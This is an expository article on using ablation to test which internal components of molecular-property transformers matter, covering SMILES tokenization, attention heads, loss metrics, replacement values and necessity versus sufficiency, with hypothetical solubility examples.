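# Ablation as a causal test of internal components in transformer models for chemistry

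## Molecular transformers and what it means to ablate part of one

Ablation is a way to find out which internal parts of a trained neural network its output depends on. An experimenter disables one part, reruns the network on the same inputs and measures how much worse the output becomes. In chemistry, the networks studied this way are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Chemists train these networks to predict solubility, toxicity and other properties from a molecule's structure.

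Sultan, Sieg and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers for molecular property prediction* that these models perform about as well as existing machine-learning methods. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* that some chemists still doubt that the models learn chemistry at all and suspect them of exploiting patterns in the text that encodes a molecule. A model could score well on a test whether or not it has learned chemistry, so settling the question requires experiments on the model's parts.

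### A molecule as a string

SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. A program moves through the molecule, following each path to its end before turning back, and writes a symbol for each atom it meets. For example, acetaminophen (paracetamol) is an aromatic ring with a hydroxyl group on one side and an amide group on the other, and one SMILES string for it is `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`. Lower-case letters stand for aromatic atoms and capitals for the rest, while most hydrogens are implicit. The equals sign marks a double bond, and parentheses enclose a side branch. To write the ring as a line of text, the program breaks it at one bond and puts the digit 1 after each of the two atoms that the bond joins.

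A tokenizer then cuts the string into the units that the model processes:

```
position  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
token     C  C  (  =  O  )  N  c  1

position  10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18
token     c  c  c  (  O  )  c  c  1
```

Eleven of the eighteen tokens are atoms, and the other seven are notation. Atoms that are bonded in the molecule may not be adjacent in the text, a difficulty Lee and Nam (2022) set out to address in *Infusing Linguistic Knowledge of SMILES into Chemical Language Models*. In this string, one bond joins the carbons at positions 8 and 17, and another joins the nitrogen at position 7 to the carbon at position 2, across a branch. The model has to recover both bonds from digits and parentheses.

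Some tokenizers merge frequent runs of characters, so that one token covers several atoms. Chithrananda, Grand and Ramsundar (2020), in *ChemBERTa*, pretrained two otherwise identical models, one with a merging tokenizer and one with a tokenizer built for SMILES, and found only a narrow advantage for the SMILES tokenizer on a single toxicity task. The choice matters more for interpretation, because an atom may not have its own position when tokens are merged.

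A molecule also has many valid SMILES strings. For example, `Oc1ccc(NC(C)=O)cc1` is acetaminophen again, written starting from the hydroxyl oxygen. To avoid this ambiguity, most groups use a program to choose one canonical string per molecule. In *Large-Scale Chemical Language Representations Capture Molecular Structure and Properties*, Ross, Belgodere and colleagues (2021) did this for the 1.1 billion molecules on which they trained MoLFormer, one of the most widely studied models of this kind.

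### From tokens to a predicted property

Most property predictors use only the encoder half of the original transformer, which reads the whole string at once. Eleven of the sixteen sequence-based models that Sultan and colleagues list are encoder-only. The encoder turns each token into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in MoLFormer. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every later part of the network reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

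Attention heads do the moving between positions. At each position *i*, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors of all positions and converts the scores into attention weights α that sum to one. It then collects the value vectors *v* of the other positions in proportion to those weights:

$$o_i^{h} = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, v_j^{h}\Big) W_O^{h}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}^{h} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^{h}\cdot k_j^{h}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

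A head that had learned to match ring digits, for instance, could give position 17 of acetaminophen a large weight on position 8 and so carry information across the bond that closes the ring. (MoLFormer uses a cheaper approximation of the softmax, but the flow is the same.)

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the usual textbook form, in which the layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head, *W*<sub>O</sub><sup>h</sup> above, gives an equivalent sum:

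$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} o_i^{h}, \qquad\text{then}\qquad x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i)$$

The sum is what makes ablation of a single head possible. Each head contributes its own term, and an experimenter can take out one term and leave the other eleven as they are. (The formulas omit the normalization steps that rescale the stream.)

The feed-forward block (FFN) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. The hidden units are the neurons. MFBERT, from *Large-Scale Distributed Training of Transformers for Chemical Fingerprinting* (Abdel-Aty and Gould, 2022), has 3,072 neurons in each block and 36,864 across its twelve layers, compared with 144 attention heads. Models can be much smaller; the solubility-related predictor in *A smile is all you need* (2022) has only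 two layers.

After the last layer the model still has one vector per token and needs one number per molecule. MoLFormer and MFBERT both average over positions, a step called pooling, and pass the result to a small network *r*, the readout:

$$\hat{y} = r\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{(12)}\right)$$

Averaging the token representations gives a closing parenthesis the same weight as an oxygen atom. An attention head that writes only to punctuation tokens can therefore still change a predicted solubility, and the positions a head writes to are a poor guide to whether it matters.

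In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden tokens in unlabelled molecules. In fine-tuning, it learns to predict one property from a much smaller labelled set. Fine-tuning usually updates both the encoder and the readout. Ablation tests of property prediction are normally run on the fine-tuned model, where a head may not have the same role it had in filling in tokens.

### Atoms as positions

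A graph transformer does away with the string. In the Molecule Attention Transformer (MAT), which Maziarka, Danel and colleagues (2020), in *Molecule Attention Transformer*, introduced, each position is an atom, and its starting vector encodes the element, the number of neighbours and hydrogens, the charge, and whether the atom belongs to a ring or an aromatic system. Acetaminophen occupies eleven positions, plus one for an artificial "dummy" atom that gives heads somewhere to put their attention when they find nothing relevant. There are no brackets or ring digits to decode, because the model receives the bonds directly. Each head mixes three sources:

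$$\Big(\lambda_a\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}\big) + \lambda_d\, g(D) + \lambda_g A\Big)V$$

*A* records which atoms share a bond, *D* holds the distances between atoms in a computed three-dimensional shape, *g* turns large distances into small weights, and the three λ are fixed settings. Pooling and readout work much as before.

Under this formula, zeroing a whole MAT head removes its share of the bond and distance information along with its learned attention. To test the learned part alone, an experimenter would have to replace only the softmax term. This distinction does not arise in a SMILES model, because anything a head encodes about bonds is in its learned weights.

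### Ablation and two things that resemble it

Ablation in the sense used here is an intervention on a model that has finished training. The weights stay fixed and the molecule stays the same. During the forward pass, the experimenter replaces the activity of one component *c*, say the output of head 3 in layer 5, with an uninformative value *r* (zero, an average, or the activity from another molecule), and lets the rest of the network run on the altered residual stream. The ablation effect is the change in loss on the same set of molecules *S*:

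$$\Delta_c = \mathcal{L}\big(f_{c \leftarrow r};\, S\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f;\, S\big)$$

A positive Δ means the ablation harmed performance. Every later layer receives the altered stream, so Δ includes all downstream effects of the missing activity. A head in layer 5 can matter solely because a head in layer 9 uses its output.

Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" for a different procedure, in which researchers remove an element of the design, train a new model without it and compare the scores. Maziarka and colleagues did this for each of the three sources in MAT, repeating the search for good training settings each time. On ESOL, a standard set of measured water solubilities, the full model had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.286 in standardized units. The error was 0.316 without bonds, 0.306 without learned attention and 0.281 without distances.

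As the last figure shows, a model trained without distances predicts solubility as well as one trained with them, so a designer can leave them out for this task. The full model may well still rely on its distance term and fail if someone removes it after training, because it never had to learn the alternative that the retrained model found.

In their ablation studies of MoLFormer, Ross and colleagues compare the twelve-layer model with a six-layer version that they pretrained separately. The errors on ESOL are practically equal (0.2787 and 0.2798), but because the smaller model was trained separately, this does not show that six layers of the larger one are idle. On a lipophilicity dataset the six-layer model did clearly worse (0.649 against 0.530), so depth matters for some tasks. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *DFusMol*, likewise compare variants of their architecture with and without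 its adjacency matrix, distance matrix and attention module. Such comparisons show what a design needs in order to learn a task, but not which components a given trained model uses.

Masking atoms in the input is the other method that resembles ablation. The experimenter hides or alters part of the molecule and observes how the prediction changes. Like ablation, this is a causal intervention on a trained model with fixed weights, but it acts on the input and so changes what every component receives. If hiding the hydroxyl oxygen of acetaminophen, token 14, lowers the predicted solubility, then the prediction depends on that token, but the result does not locate the dependence in any of the 144 heads or the feed-forward blocks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Explainable Molecular Property Prediction* that explanations from input perturbation can change drastically when the perturbation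 changes only slightly.

"Masking" also refers to a pretraining task, which trains the model and does not test its components. MoLFormer's pretraining selects 15% of the tokens and replaces most of them with a mask symbol for the model to fill in. MAT's pretraining does the same with 15% of the atoms.

### What attention maps suggest and cannot settle

Before ablation, researchers mostly looked inside molecular transformers by plotting their attention weights, which are easy to extract and show which tokens attend to which. Chithrananda and colleagues reported units in ChemBERTa that picked out functional groups and aromatic rings, and others that tracked closing brackets. In *BERT Learns (and Teaches) Chemistry* (2020), several heads in the tenth layer attended heavily to carbon chains after fine-tuning on logP, a measure of how much more readily a compound dissolves in oil than in water.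 The pretrained model did not show this pattern. Attending to carbon chains makes chemical sense for this task because longer chains raise logP.

The map in the MAT paper is more careful than most. Maziarka and colleagues inspected the attention matrices by hand and chose six first-layer heads that seemed to respond to particular kinds of atom. They wrote each pattern down as a substructure query and checked it on molecules from a blood–brain barrier dataset. The attention weights on matching and non-matching atoms differed significantly for all six heads. Four of them show the range:

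| What the head appears to track | Mean weight on matching atoms | Mean weight on other atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur | 0.330 | 0.001 |
| Nitrogen in aromatic rings | 0.228 | 0.005 |
| Oxygen in carbonyl groups | 0.095 | 0.006 |
| Nitrogen outside rings | 0.061 | 0.002 |

Based on the sulfur row, "sulfur detector" is a fair description of where this MAT head's attention goes. But the attention pattern doesn't establish that the model uses the head when it predicts whether a compound enters the brain.

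The attention map displays α, but the head adds α multiplied by the value vectors and the output matrix to the residual stream. If those products are small, a weight of 0.330 has almost no effect. If they are large, they may still point in a direction that later layers and the readout ignore. Even if the readout does respond to sulfur, that information can reach it without the head, because each atom's starting vector already includes the element and the residual stream carries that vector forward. The sulfur head may still be useful, but the map can't establish this because it is the same in all of these cases.

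Ross and colleagues compared attention with the real distances between atoms, in MoLFormer and in a variant with standard ("full") attention. For atoms 2 to 4 Å apart, the cosine similarity between the attention map and the distance map was between 0.716 and 0.730 in every layer they list, for both models. Yet the full-attention variant, without fine-tuning, predicted quantum-chemical properties much worse. Two models can therefore have attention maps that match molecular geometry equally well but differ widely in what they can predict. The scores are also hard to interpret alone, because two arrays of non-negative numbers have a positive cosine similarity even when they are unrelated.

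Kadem and Zheng trace an earlier dispute over this problem in research on language models. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found in the same year that removing highly attended words often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes ruined the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a human expert, from faithful ones, which correctly describe what the model computes. It is plausible that a model predicts logP using heads that attend to carbon chains, but whether this explanation is faithful depends on how the prediction changes when those heads are altered.

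Michel and colleagues ran that kind of test on BERT, a language model with 144 heads, by setting heads to zero. Most heads contributed little, and those with the highest average attention were not always the important ones. These results are for text and may not hold for molecules, although attention and ablation have since given conflicting results in graph transformers too.

Chemistry papers have applied this lesson unevenly. Abdel-Aty and Gould show a head in MFBERT that links the carbon and oxygen of a carbonyl group in aspirin, but they add that not all heads seem to learn useful chemical features and that features nobody can interpret carry significant weight in the output. Liu and colleagues make a much stronger claim with less evidence. They conclude from the attention scores for one molecule that their model is effective because it identifies and uses key chemical features, which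 is a causal claim based on a visualization. *Beyond Learning on Molecules by Weakly Supervising on Molecules* (2026) still illustrates a link between task and molecule with heads that connect the predicted value to fluorine atoms. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) instead looks for circuits, groups of components that jointly carry out a computation such as matching ring digits. However, it studies a model that generates SMILES, and showing that a head keeps those strings valid does not show that it helps to predict a property.

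Attention maps are still useful for generating hypotheses. If a map highlights six of the 144 heads, those six are a reasonable place to start ablating.

### A worked example: predicting solubility

The example used here is a hypothetical encoder for canonical SMILES with 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in all), a residual stream of 768 dimensions, mean pooling and a small readout. It is pretrained on unlabelled molecules and fine-tuned on ESOL to predict the logarithm of aqueous solubility in moles per litre. Any ablation results given for it are also hypothetical. The closest published model is MFBERT, which has the same number of layers and heads, the same pooling and a version fine-tuned for ESOL.

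ESOL contains 1,128 compounds. A random 80/10/10 split gives about 902 for training, 113 for validation and 113 for testing. The ablation effect of a head is the increase in RMSE on the test compounds when the head's output is replaced with another value.

The only sensible baseline for an ablation is the intact model's own error. Published ESOL scores come from such different setups that an increase of 0.05 in error would mean something different in each. Maziarka and colleagues standardized the solubility values. Liu and colleagues report 0.668 on a harder split that keeps molecules with the same core structure together. Abdel-Aty and Gould report scores from 1.287 down to 0.423 on random splits, depending on fine-tuning and the predictor they put on top of the encoder.

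The small test set matters too, since each compound is almost 1% of it. If a head serves only a rare group, such as nitro compounds, ablating it may affect predictions for just a handful of test molecules. The heads to be tested also outnumber the molecules in the test set.

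## Stating the claim that an ablation is to test

Written out for a set *S* of *n* molecules with structures *x*<sub>i</sub> and measured values *y*<sub>i</sub>, the ablation effect of component *C* is a difference between two mean losses:

$$\Delta(C, r, S, \ell) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{C \leftarrow r}(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

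Here ℓ is the loss on one molecule, such as the squared error. Both means are taken over the same *n* molecules, so Δ is also the mean of *n* paired differences, and a researcher can check whether most of the molecules contribute to it or only two or three. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure importance with a gap of the same form and define an uninformative replacement as one that does not depend on the current input.

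### What "necessary" leaves open

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. This definition suits behaviours that are either present or absent, such as a language model naming the right city. A solubility predictor returns a number whatever the experimenter removes, so removing a component can only make its predictions less accurate, by some amount and on some molecules.

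The claim "Head 3 in layer 5 is necessary for predicting solubility" is too vague to test. A testable version, with hypothetical numbers, is that replacing the head's output at every token with its average over the training compounds raises the RMSE on the 113 test compounds from 0.60 to 0.72 log units. The answer may change if the test ablates the whole layer, replaces the output with zero, includes only the nitro compounds, or uses a score other than RMSE, and the different answers may all be correct.

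*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much such choices can change a result. The paper examines a well-known circuit in the language model GPT-2, a group of heads that helps it work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The researchers who discovered the circuit had ablated everything outside it and recovered 87% of the intact model's margin between the right name and the wrong one. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways. The score rose substantially when they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, and fell when they replaced activity with that from another sentence instead of an average. The score also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over sentences. Some combinations gave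 scores above 100% or below 0%.

They also give a case in which the reason for the disagreement is clear. A compiler built a tiny transformer from a known program, so we know how it works. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which the program needs. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, but inserting activity from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. The connection is therefore necessary under the first replacement but not the second. A head in a solubility model that adds the same vector for every molecule would give the same pair of results.

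### Four claims that sound alike

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models and found that roughly half admit a stronger reading than their evidence supports. Ablations of a property predictor invite the same slippage, because "the model uses this head for solubility" could mean any of the following:

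| Claim about the head | Test | Measured values needed |
|---|---|---|
| It changes the prediction for acetaminophen | Rerun acetaminophen with the head replaced and compare the two outputs | None |
| It lowers the average error | Compare the error on test compounds with and without the head | Solubility |
| It serves solubility selectively | Compare the damage with that to other predictions of similar difficulty | Solubility and the other properties |
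| It carries information about solubility | Decode solubility from the head's output, then move that output into another molecule's run | Solubility, for the decoding |

The claim about acetaminophen is the easiest to check. *DARTS-GT* (2025), a study of graph transformers, also measures effects on single inputs, although it uses labels. It scores a head separately for each graph by the change in loss when only that head is masked. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about claims of this kind. They class necessity for one particular input as a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed. This is less of a problem for a deterministic predictor, because the experimenter can rerun the molecule with every weight and every earlier activation held fixed. However, the rerun gives no reason to expect the same effect in another molecule.

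An average does not show what happens in individual cases. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit reproduced the intact model's behaviour on average but not for many single sentences. Likewise, if a head affects predictions only for nitro compounds, its average effect would misdescribe most of the test set.

A model fine-tuned only on ESOL cannot show that a head is selective for solubility, because it predicts no other property for comparison. Removing a head that keeps the token representations usable would harm any prediction, so worse solubility predictions alone cannot distinguish that head from one specific to solubility.

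A head can matter to a model's predictions without carrying any information about the molecule. Suppose it adds the same vector for every molecule, and the later layers have learned to work with that vector present. Zeroing the head would damage the predictions, even though nobody could tell two molecules apart from its output. It is also a mistake to conclude that a network uses a quantity just because a probe (a small model trained to read that quantity from the activations) can find it. Joshi and colleagues list this mistake among the common gaps between evidence and claim.

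### A prediction can move without getting worse

Four invented compounds show why the metric matters. The values are logarithms of solubility.

| Compound | Measured | Intact model | Head ablated | Signed change | Change in absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.6 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −2.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −4.0 | −3.9 | −4.5 | −0.6 | +0.4 |

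Ablating the head moves the predictions by an average of 0.6 log units in either direction, a factor of four in solubility, but the RMSE is 0.36 before and after, and the signed changes average zero. The head affects every prediction, but someone who looked only at the RMSE and the mean signed change would conclude that the model does not use it.

The algebra of squared error explains the result. Write *d*<sub>i</sub> for the signed change in prediction *i*, and *e*<sub>i</sub> for the intact model's error, predicted minus measured. The change in mean squared error is then

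$$\Delta_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 \;+\; \frac{2}{n}\sum_i d_i\, e_i$$

The term with *d*² measures how much the predictions move and is never negative. The term with *e* is negative when the ablation happens to move predictions in the direction opposite to their existing errors. For the four compounds, the terms are 0.38 and −0.38.

This is also a reason to measure Δ on test compounds. A fine-tuned model may fit its training compounds almost exactly. Their *e*<sub>i</sub> are then close to zero, so nearly any change in the predictions counts as harm.

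Li and Janson prefer to compare the ablated model with the intact model's own predictions, which for squared error leaves only the movement term. This comparison needs no labels, so a researcher could run it on thousands of unlabelled molecules instead of only 113. However, it measures changes in predictions, which can occur without a change in accuracy. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that, on average, makes its predictions neither better nor worse. Removing the noise would change the predictions but not the average accuracy, so whether the noisy part counts as important depends on whether the aim is to explain the model's behaviour or its accuracy.

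Signed changes are most useful for chemistry when a researcher sorts them by structure. If ablating a head lowers the prediction for nearly every compound with a hydroxyl group and for few others, the head was raising those predictions relative to the replacement value. Averaging over all compounds could hide this pattern.

RMSE, the usual score on ESOL, gives large errors extra weight. If the intact model's RMSE is 0.60 and an ablation raises the error on one compound from 0.6 to 3.0 but leaves the other 112 unchanged, the RMSE rises to 0.66, while the mean absolute error rises by only 0.02. Reporting both measures, along with the per-molecule changes, makes it easy to see when a single compound is behind the increase.

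For yes-or-no properties, such as whether a compound enters the brain, the common score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive compound scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The loss is then 1 − AUC, so that positive Δ still means harm. ROC-AUC depends only on the ranking, so an ablation that adds the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. By contrast, adding 0.5 to every solubility prediction would raise an RMSE of 0.60 to 0.78 if the original errors averaged zero. With ten positives and ten negatives there are 100 pairs, and reversing one of them changes the AUC by 0.01, while score changes that don't alter the ranking have no effect on it.

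Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that when many components each contribute a little, a discrete metric can attribute the whole effect to the one that pushes the output over a threshold. They recommend computing several metrics, at least one of them continuous. For a classifier, the score before it is converted to a probability is a good candidate, because equal changes in that score produce very unequal changes in probability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) identifies assumptions behind patching studies, one of which is that the metric reflects the causal property of interest.

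### Keeping the readout or refitting it

After ablating a head, an experimenter can keep the existing readout or fit a new one to the altered representations. Keeping the existing readout tests whether the trained predictor depended on the head, while fitting a new one tests whether the information needed for the prediction is still available in the altered representations.

The measured effect of an ablation can depend heavily on whether the readout is refitted. Suppose the intact model has an RMSE of 0.60, and ablating a head in layer 11 raises it to 0.85. The experimenter then keeps the head ablated, fits a new readout on the training compounds, and gets 0.62 on the test compounds. The trained predictor relied on the head, but almost everything it got from the head may also have been present elsewhere in the pooled vector, in a direction that the old readout ignored. A less interesting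 explanation is that the ablation shifted every representation by the same amount, and the new readout corrected for the shift. If the refitted model's RMSE had stayed at 0.84, the information would have been gone, or at least inaccessible to that kind of readout.

The fair baseline for the refitted model is the intact encoder with a readout refitted in the same way, since the new fitting procedure may be better or worse than the original. Overfitting is a real danger because even a linear readout of the 768-number pooled vector has almost enough parameters to fit the values of the about 902 training compounds exactly. The experimenter has to regularize the readout and choose the regularization strength on the validation compounds, separately for the ablated and intact encoders.

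Refitting the readout changes its weights, so the result is not an ablation effect as defined by the formula above. If the refitted readout predicts well, that does not show that the original predictor used the surviving information. Concluding that it did would repeat the probe error, because a refitted readout is a probe on the pooled vector. If the experimenter also updates the encoder, the comparison tests the design, as with the retrained versions of MAT.

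### Necessity and sufficiency

A necessity test removes a component and leaves the rest of the model, while a sufficiency test keeps the component and removes the rest, or a stated part of it. Removing only a stated part matters because a single head in layer 5 could not predict anything if every other component were gone. Kadem and Zheng trace both tests to Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 criteria for faithful explanations, under which removing the parts identified as important should do substantial damage and removing the parts identified as unimportant should do little.

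*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scores sufficiency and necessity separately for circuits in language models. For sufficiency, it measures accuracy while the connections outside the circuit receive activity from other inputs. For necessity, it keeps only the connections outside the circuit intact and measures accuracy, which should be close to zero. It also compares every circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

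Restoration is another way to test sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it for pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, and such pairs can be written in SMILES. Replacing the hydroxyl group of acetaminophen, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, with fluorine gives `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(F)cc1`, which differs in one of 18 tokens. The experimenter runs the model on the fluorine compound but inserts one head's activity from the acetaminophen run. If the prediction moves to the value for acetaminophen, the inserted activity was sufficient to restore that value. Inserting the head's activity from the fluorine run into the acetaminophen run tests necessity.

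Whether a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient are separate questions, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits. In the first, the output needs both A and B, so damaging either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it because the other is still damaged. In the second, either A or B is enough, so restoring one repairs the output, but damaging one has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified one-block model. The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activity differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its activity on one of them, and neither effect limits the other. If several components each carry enough of the difference to change the output, each is sufficient but none is necessary.

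A near-zero Δ for one head in the solubility model does not show that the head is unused, since a second head may supply the same information or compensate for the loss. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) add in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that testing one component at a time generally cannot show whether a head's effect would persist if another head changed.

Restoration can also mislead, because a late component has already received the output of everything before it. Restoring that component can repair the prediction without showing where the relevant computation took place. In the extreme case, restoring the pooled vector always restores the prediction. Miller and colleagues point out a second problem, which is that when clean activity enters a damaged run, its signal can travel on through components outside the group under test. Ablating everything outside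 the group prevents this.

Negative components, heads whose removal improves performance, also complicate claims about groups. A group that contains half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can match the full model's score while leaving out much of its computation. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Comparing the group's outputs with the intact model's predictions helps, because a deviation in either direction then counts against the group.

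In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the language model GPT-J represents numbers as points on a generalized helix, a curve that combines a straight line with several circles. To test sufficiency, they ran the model on an altered addition problem and inserted a helix fitted to the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the complete activation. To test necessity, they removed only the helix dimensions, which hurt performance roughly as much as removing the whole activation. For multiplication by 1.5, inserting the helix raised the score by only 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the complete activation, so sufficiency for addition was a poor predictor of sufficiency for this task.

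### Transfer to another input

A component that passes tests of damage, decoding and repair may still not carry the computation that researchers attribute to it. Quirke (2026) tested this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* on attention heads in three language models (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were short questions about arithmetic, comparison, digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control.

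Quirke looked for heads whose removal damaged performance on one kind of question more than on the others. Quirke measured the damage as the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer after zeroing a head at every token. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type, removing a set of five heads did clearly selective damage. Probes could then read the question type from the selected heads' activity with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the question types at least as well.

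For the repair test, Quirke ablated a head and put back its own activity from the same prompt. Doing so at every token would undo the damage by construction. The informative version restores only some positions, either those of the question or those of the answer, and reports the fraction of the damage that this repairs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{damage after ablation} - \text{damage remaining after restoration}}{\text{damage after ablation}}$$

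The transfer test takes a head's activity from a prompt that calls for one operation, such as adding hours to a clock time, and inserts it into a matched prompt that calls for another, such as subtracting them. If the activity carries the operation, the model should switch to the answer that addition would give. Quirke required an actual change in which answer ranked highest, and used four controls:

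- A source prompt with the same operation as the target but different wording or numbers shows how much the scores move for reasons unrelated to the operation.
- A source prompt with a different operation but the same answer shows whether familiarity with the answer is responsible.
- The target's own activity should change nothing, which checks the procedure itself.
- A random change of the same size shows what any disturbance of that magnitude would do.

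None of the tested heads passed. Four that had done well on repair show the ways in which they failed:

| Model and task | Head | Recovery from question positions | Change in log-probability of the source's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | The same-operation control rose by 1.338 |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
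| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |

The Qwen head was evidently moving general context from one prompt to the other, since the control, a source prompt with no change of operation, produced a larger rise than the test did. Without the control, the test's rise of 1.209 would have looked like successful transfer of addition.

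A negative result means little if the method cannot detect a transferable state, so Quirke also applied it where one was known to exist. In Qwen, a vector that encodes a task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly called for the opposite task. Quirke also trained a two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction in three separate runs. One run developed a compact state for the operation, and inserting that state raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random vector of equal size.

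The main test involves an attention head in a large model working against an explicit instruction, and neither positive control reproduces that situation. The full set of transfer controls also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the heads contain no transferable state. The study still shows that damage, decoding and repair, even together, are not enough to establish that a head contains such a state.

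The same controls apply to molecules. If inserting a head's activity from acetaminophen into its fluorine analogue raises the predicted solubility, the head could be carrying the contribution of the hydroxyl group. Two other donor molecules help test this claim. The methyl analogue, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(C)cc1`, also has 18 tokens but no hydroxyl group. If its activity raises the prediction just as much, the hydroxyl group is not the reason. The amino analogue, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(N)cc1`, is a useful donor if the intact model predicts about the same solubility for it as for acetaminophen. An equal rise from that donor would suggest that the head carries something like overall polarity, or the predicted solubility itself.

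## What to put in place of the removed activity

The layers after an ablated head still need a vector in place of the head's output, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. This choice greatly affects the result. In the small example below, ablating one head on the same four molecules causes an error of 2.01 log units with one replacement and 0.22 with another.

### Six replacement values

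Write *a*(*x*) for the component's activity on molecule *x*, and *R* for a reference set of molecules, usually training compounds. The main choices for the replacement *r* are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & r = 0\\[4pt]
\text{mean:}\quad & r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x'\in R} a(x')\\[4pt]
\text{group mean:}\quad & r(x) = \frac{1}{|R_{g(x)}|}\sum_{x'\in R_{g(x)}} a(x')\\[4pt]
\text{resampling:}\quad & r = a(x'), \quad x' \text{ a random draw from } R\\[4pt]
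\text{edited molecule:}\quad & r(x) = a(\pi(x))\\[4pt]
\text{optimal:}\quad & r^{*} = \arg\min_{r}\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x'\in R} \ell\big(f_{C\leftarrow r}(x'),\, f(x')\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the group that *x* belongs to, such as molecules with the same ring system, and *R*<sub>g(x)</sub> contains the reference molecules in that group. π(*x*) is a minimally edited copy of *x*, and ℓ compares the ablated prediction with the intact one.

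Zero ablation tests what happens when the component contributes nothing at all. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's activity into a reference mean and a deviation that depends on the input:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Setting the activity to zero removes both parts, so it can do heavy damage even when δ is useless, as it is in a head that adds the same vector for every molecule. The study therefore treats a large effect from zeroing only as evidence of necessity under complete removal.

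Mean ablation keeps the head's mean output μ and removes δ(*x*), the part that varies with the molecule. It tests whether the predictions benefit from the head responding differently to different molecules, which is usually what a chemist wants to know. The result depends on the reference set used to compute the mean, and the head may never produce that mean for any real molecule.

Replacing a head's activity with its mean over a group of molecules tests only the head's response to differences within that group. If the molecules are grouped by ring system, the replacement keeps the information about which ring system a molecule has and removes only the head's response to the substituents. The ablation can therefore have a small effect even if the head is very important for telling ring systems apart.

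Resampling replaces the head's activity with activity the same head produces for a different molecule, the donor. This tests how much the predictions depend on the activity coming from the molecule at hand. However, the replacement also carries information about the donor. If the donor is a long alkane, later layers receive evidence of an alkane even when the molecule at hand may not contain one. The result also varies with the donor drawn, so the experimenter has to average over many donors.

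One option is to replace the head's activity with its activity on an edited molecule, such as acetaminophen with fluorine in place of the hydroxyl group. This tests how much of the head's effect depends on the edited group. Li and Janson class this as a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the input and keeps whatever the two molecules have in common. A null result for the hydroxyl group is not evidence about the head's response to the amide. The choice of edit is also subjective, and some properties may have no suitable edit.

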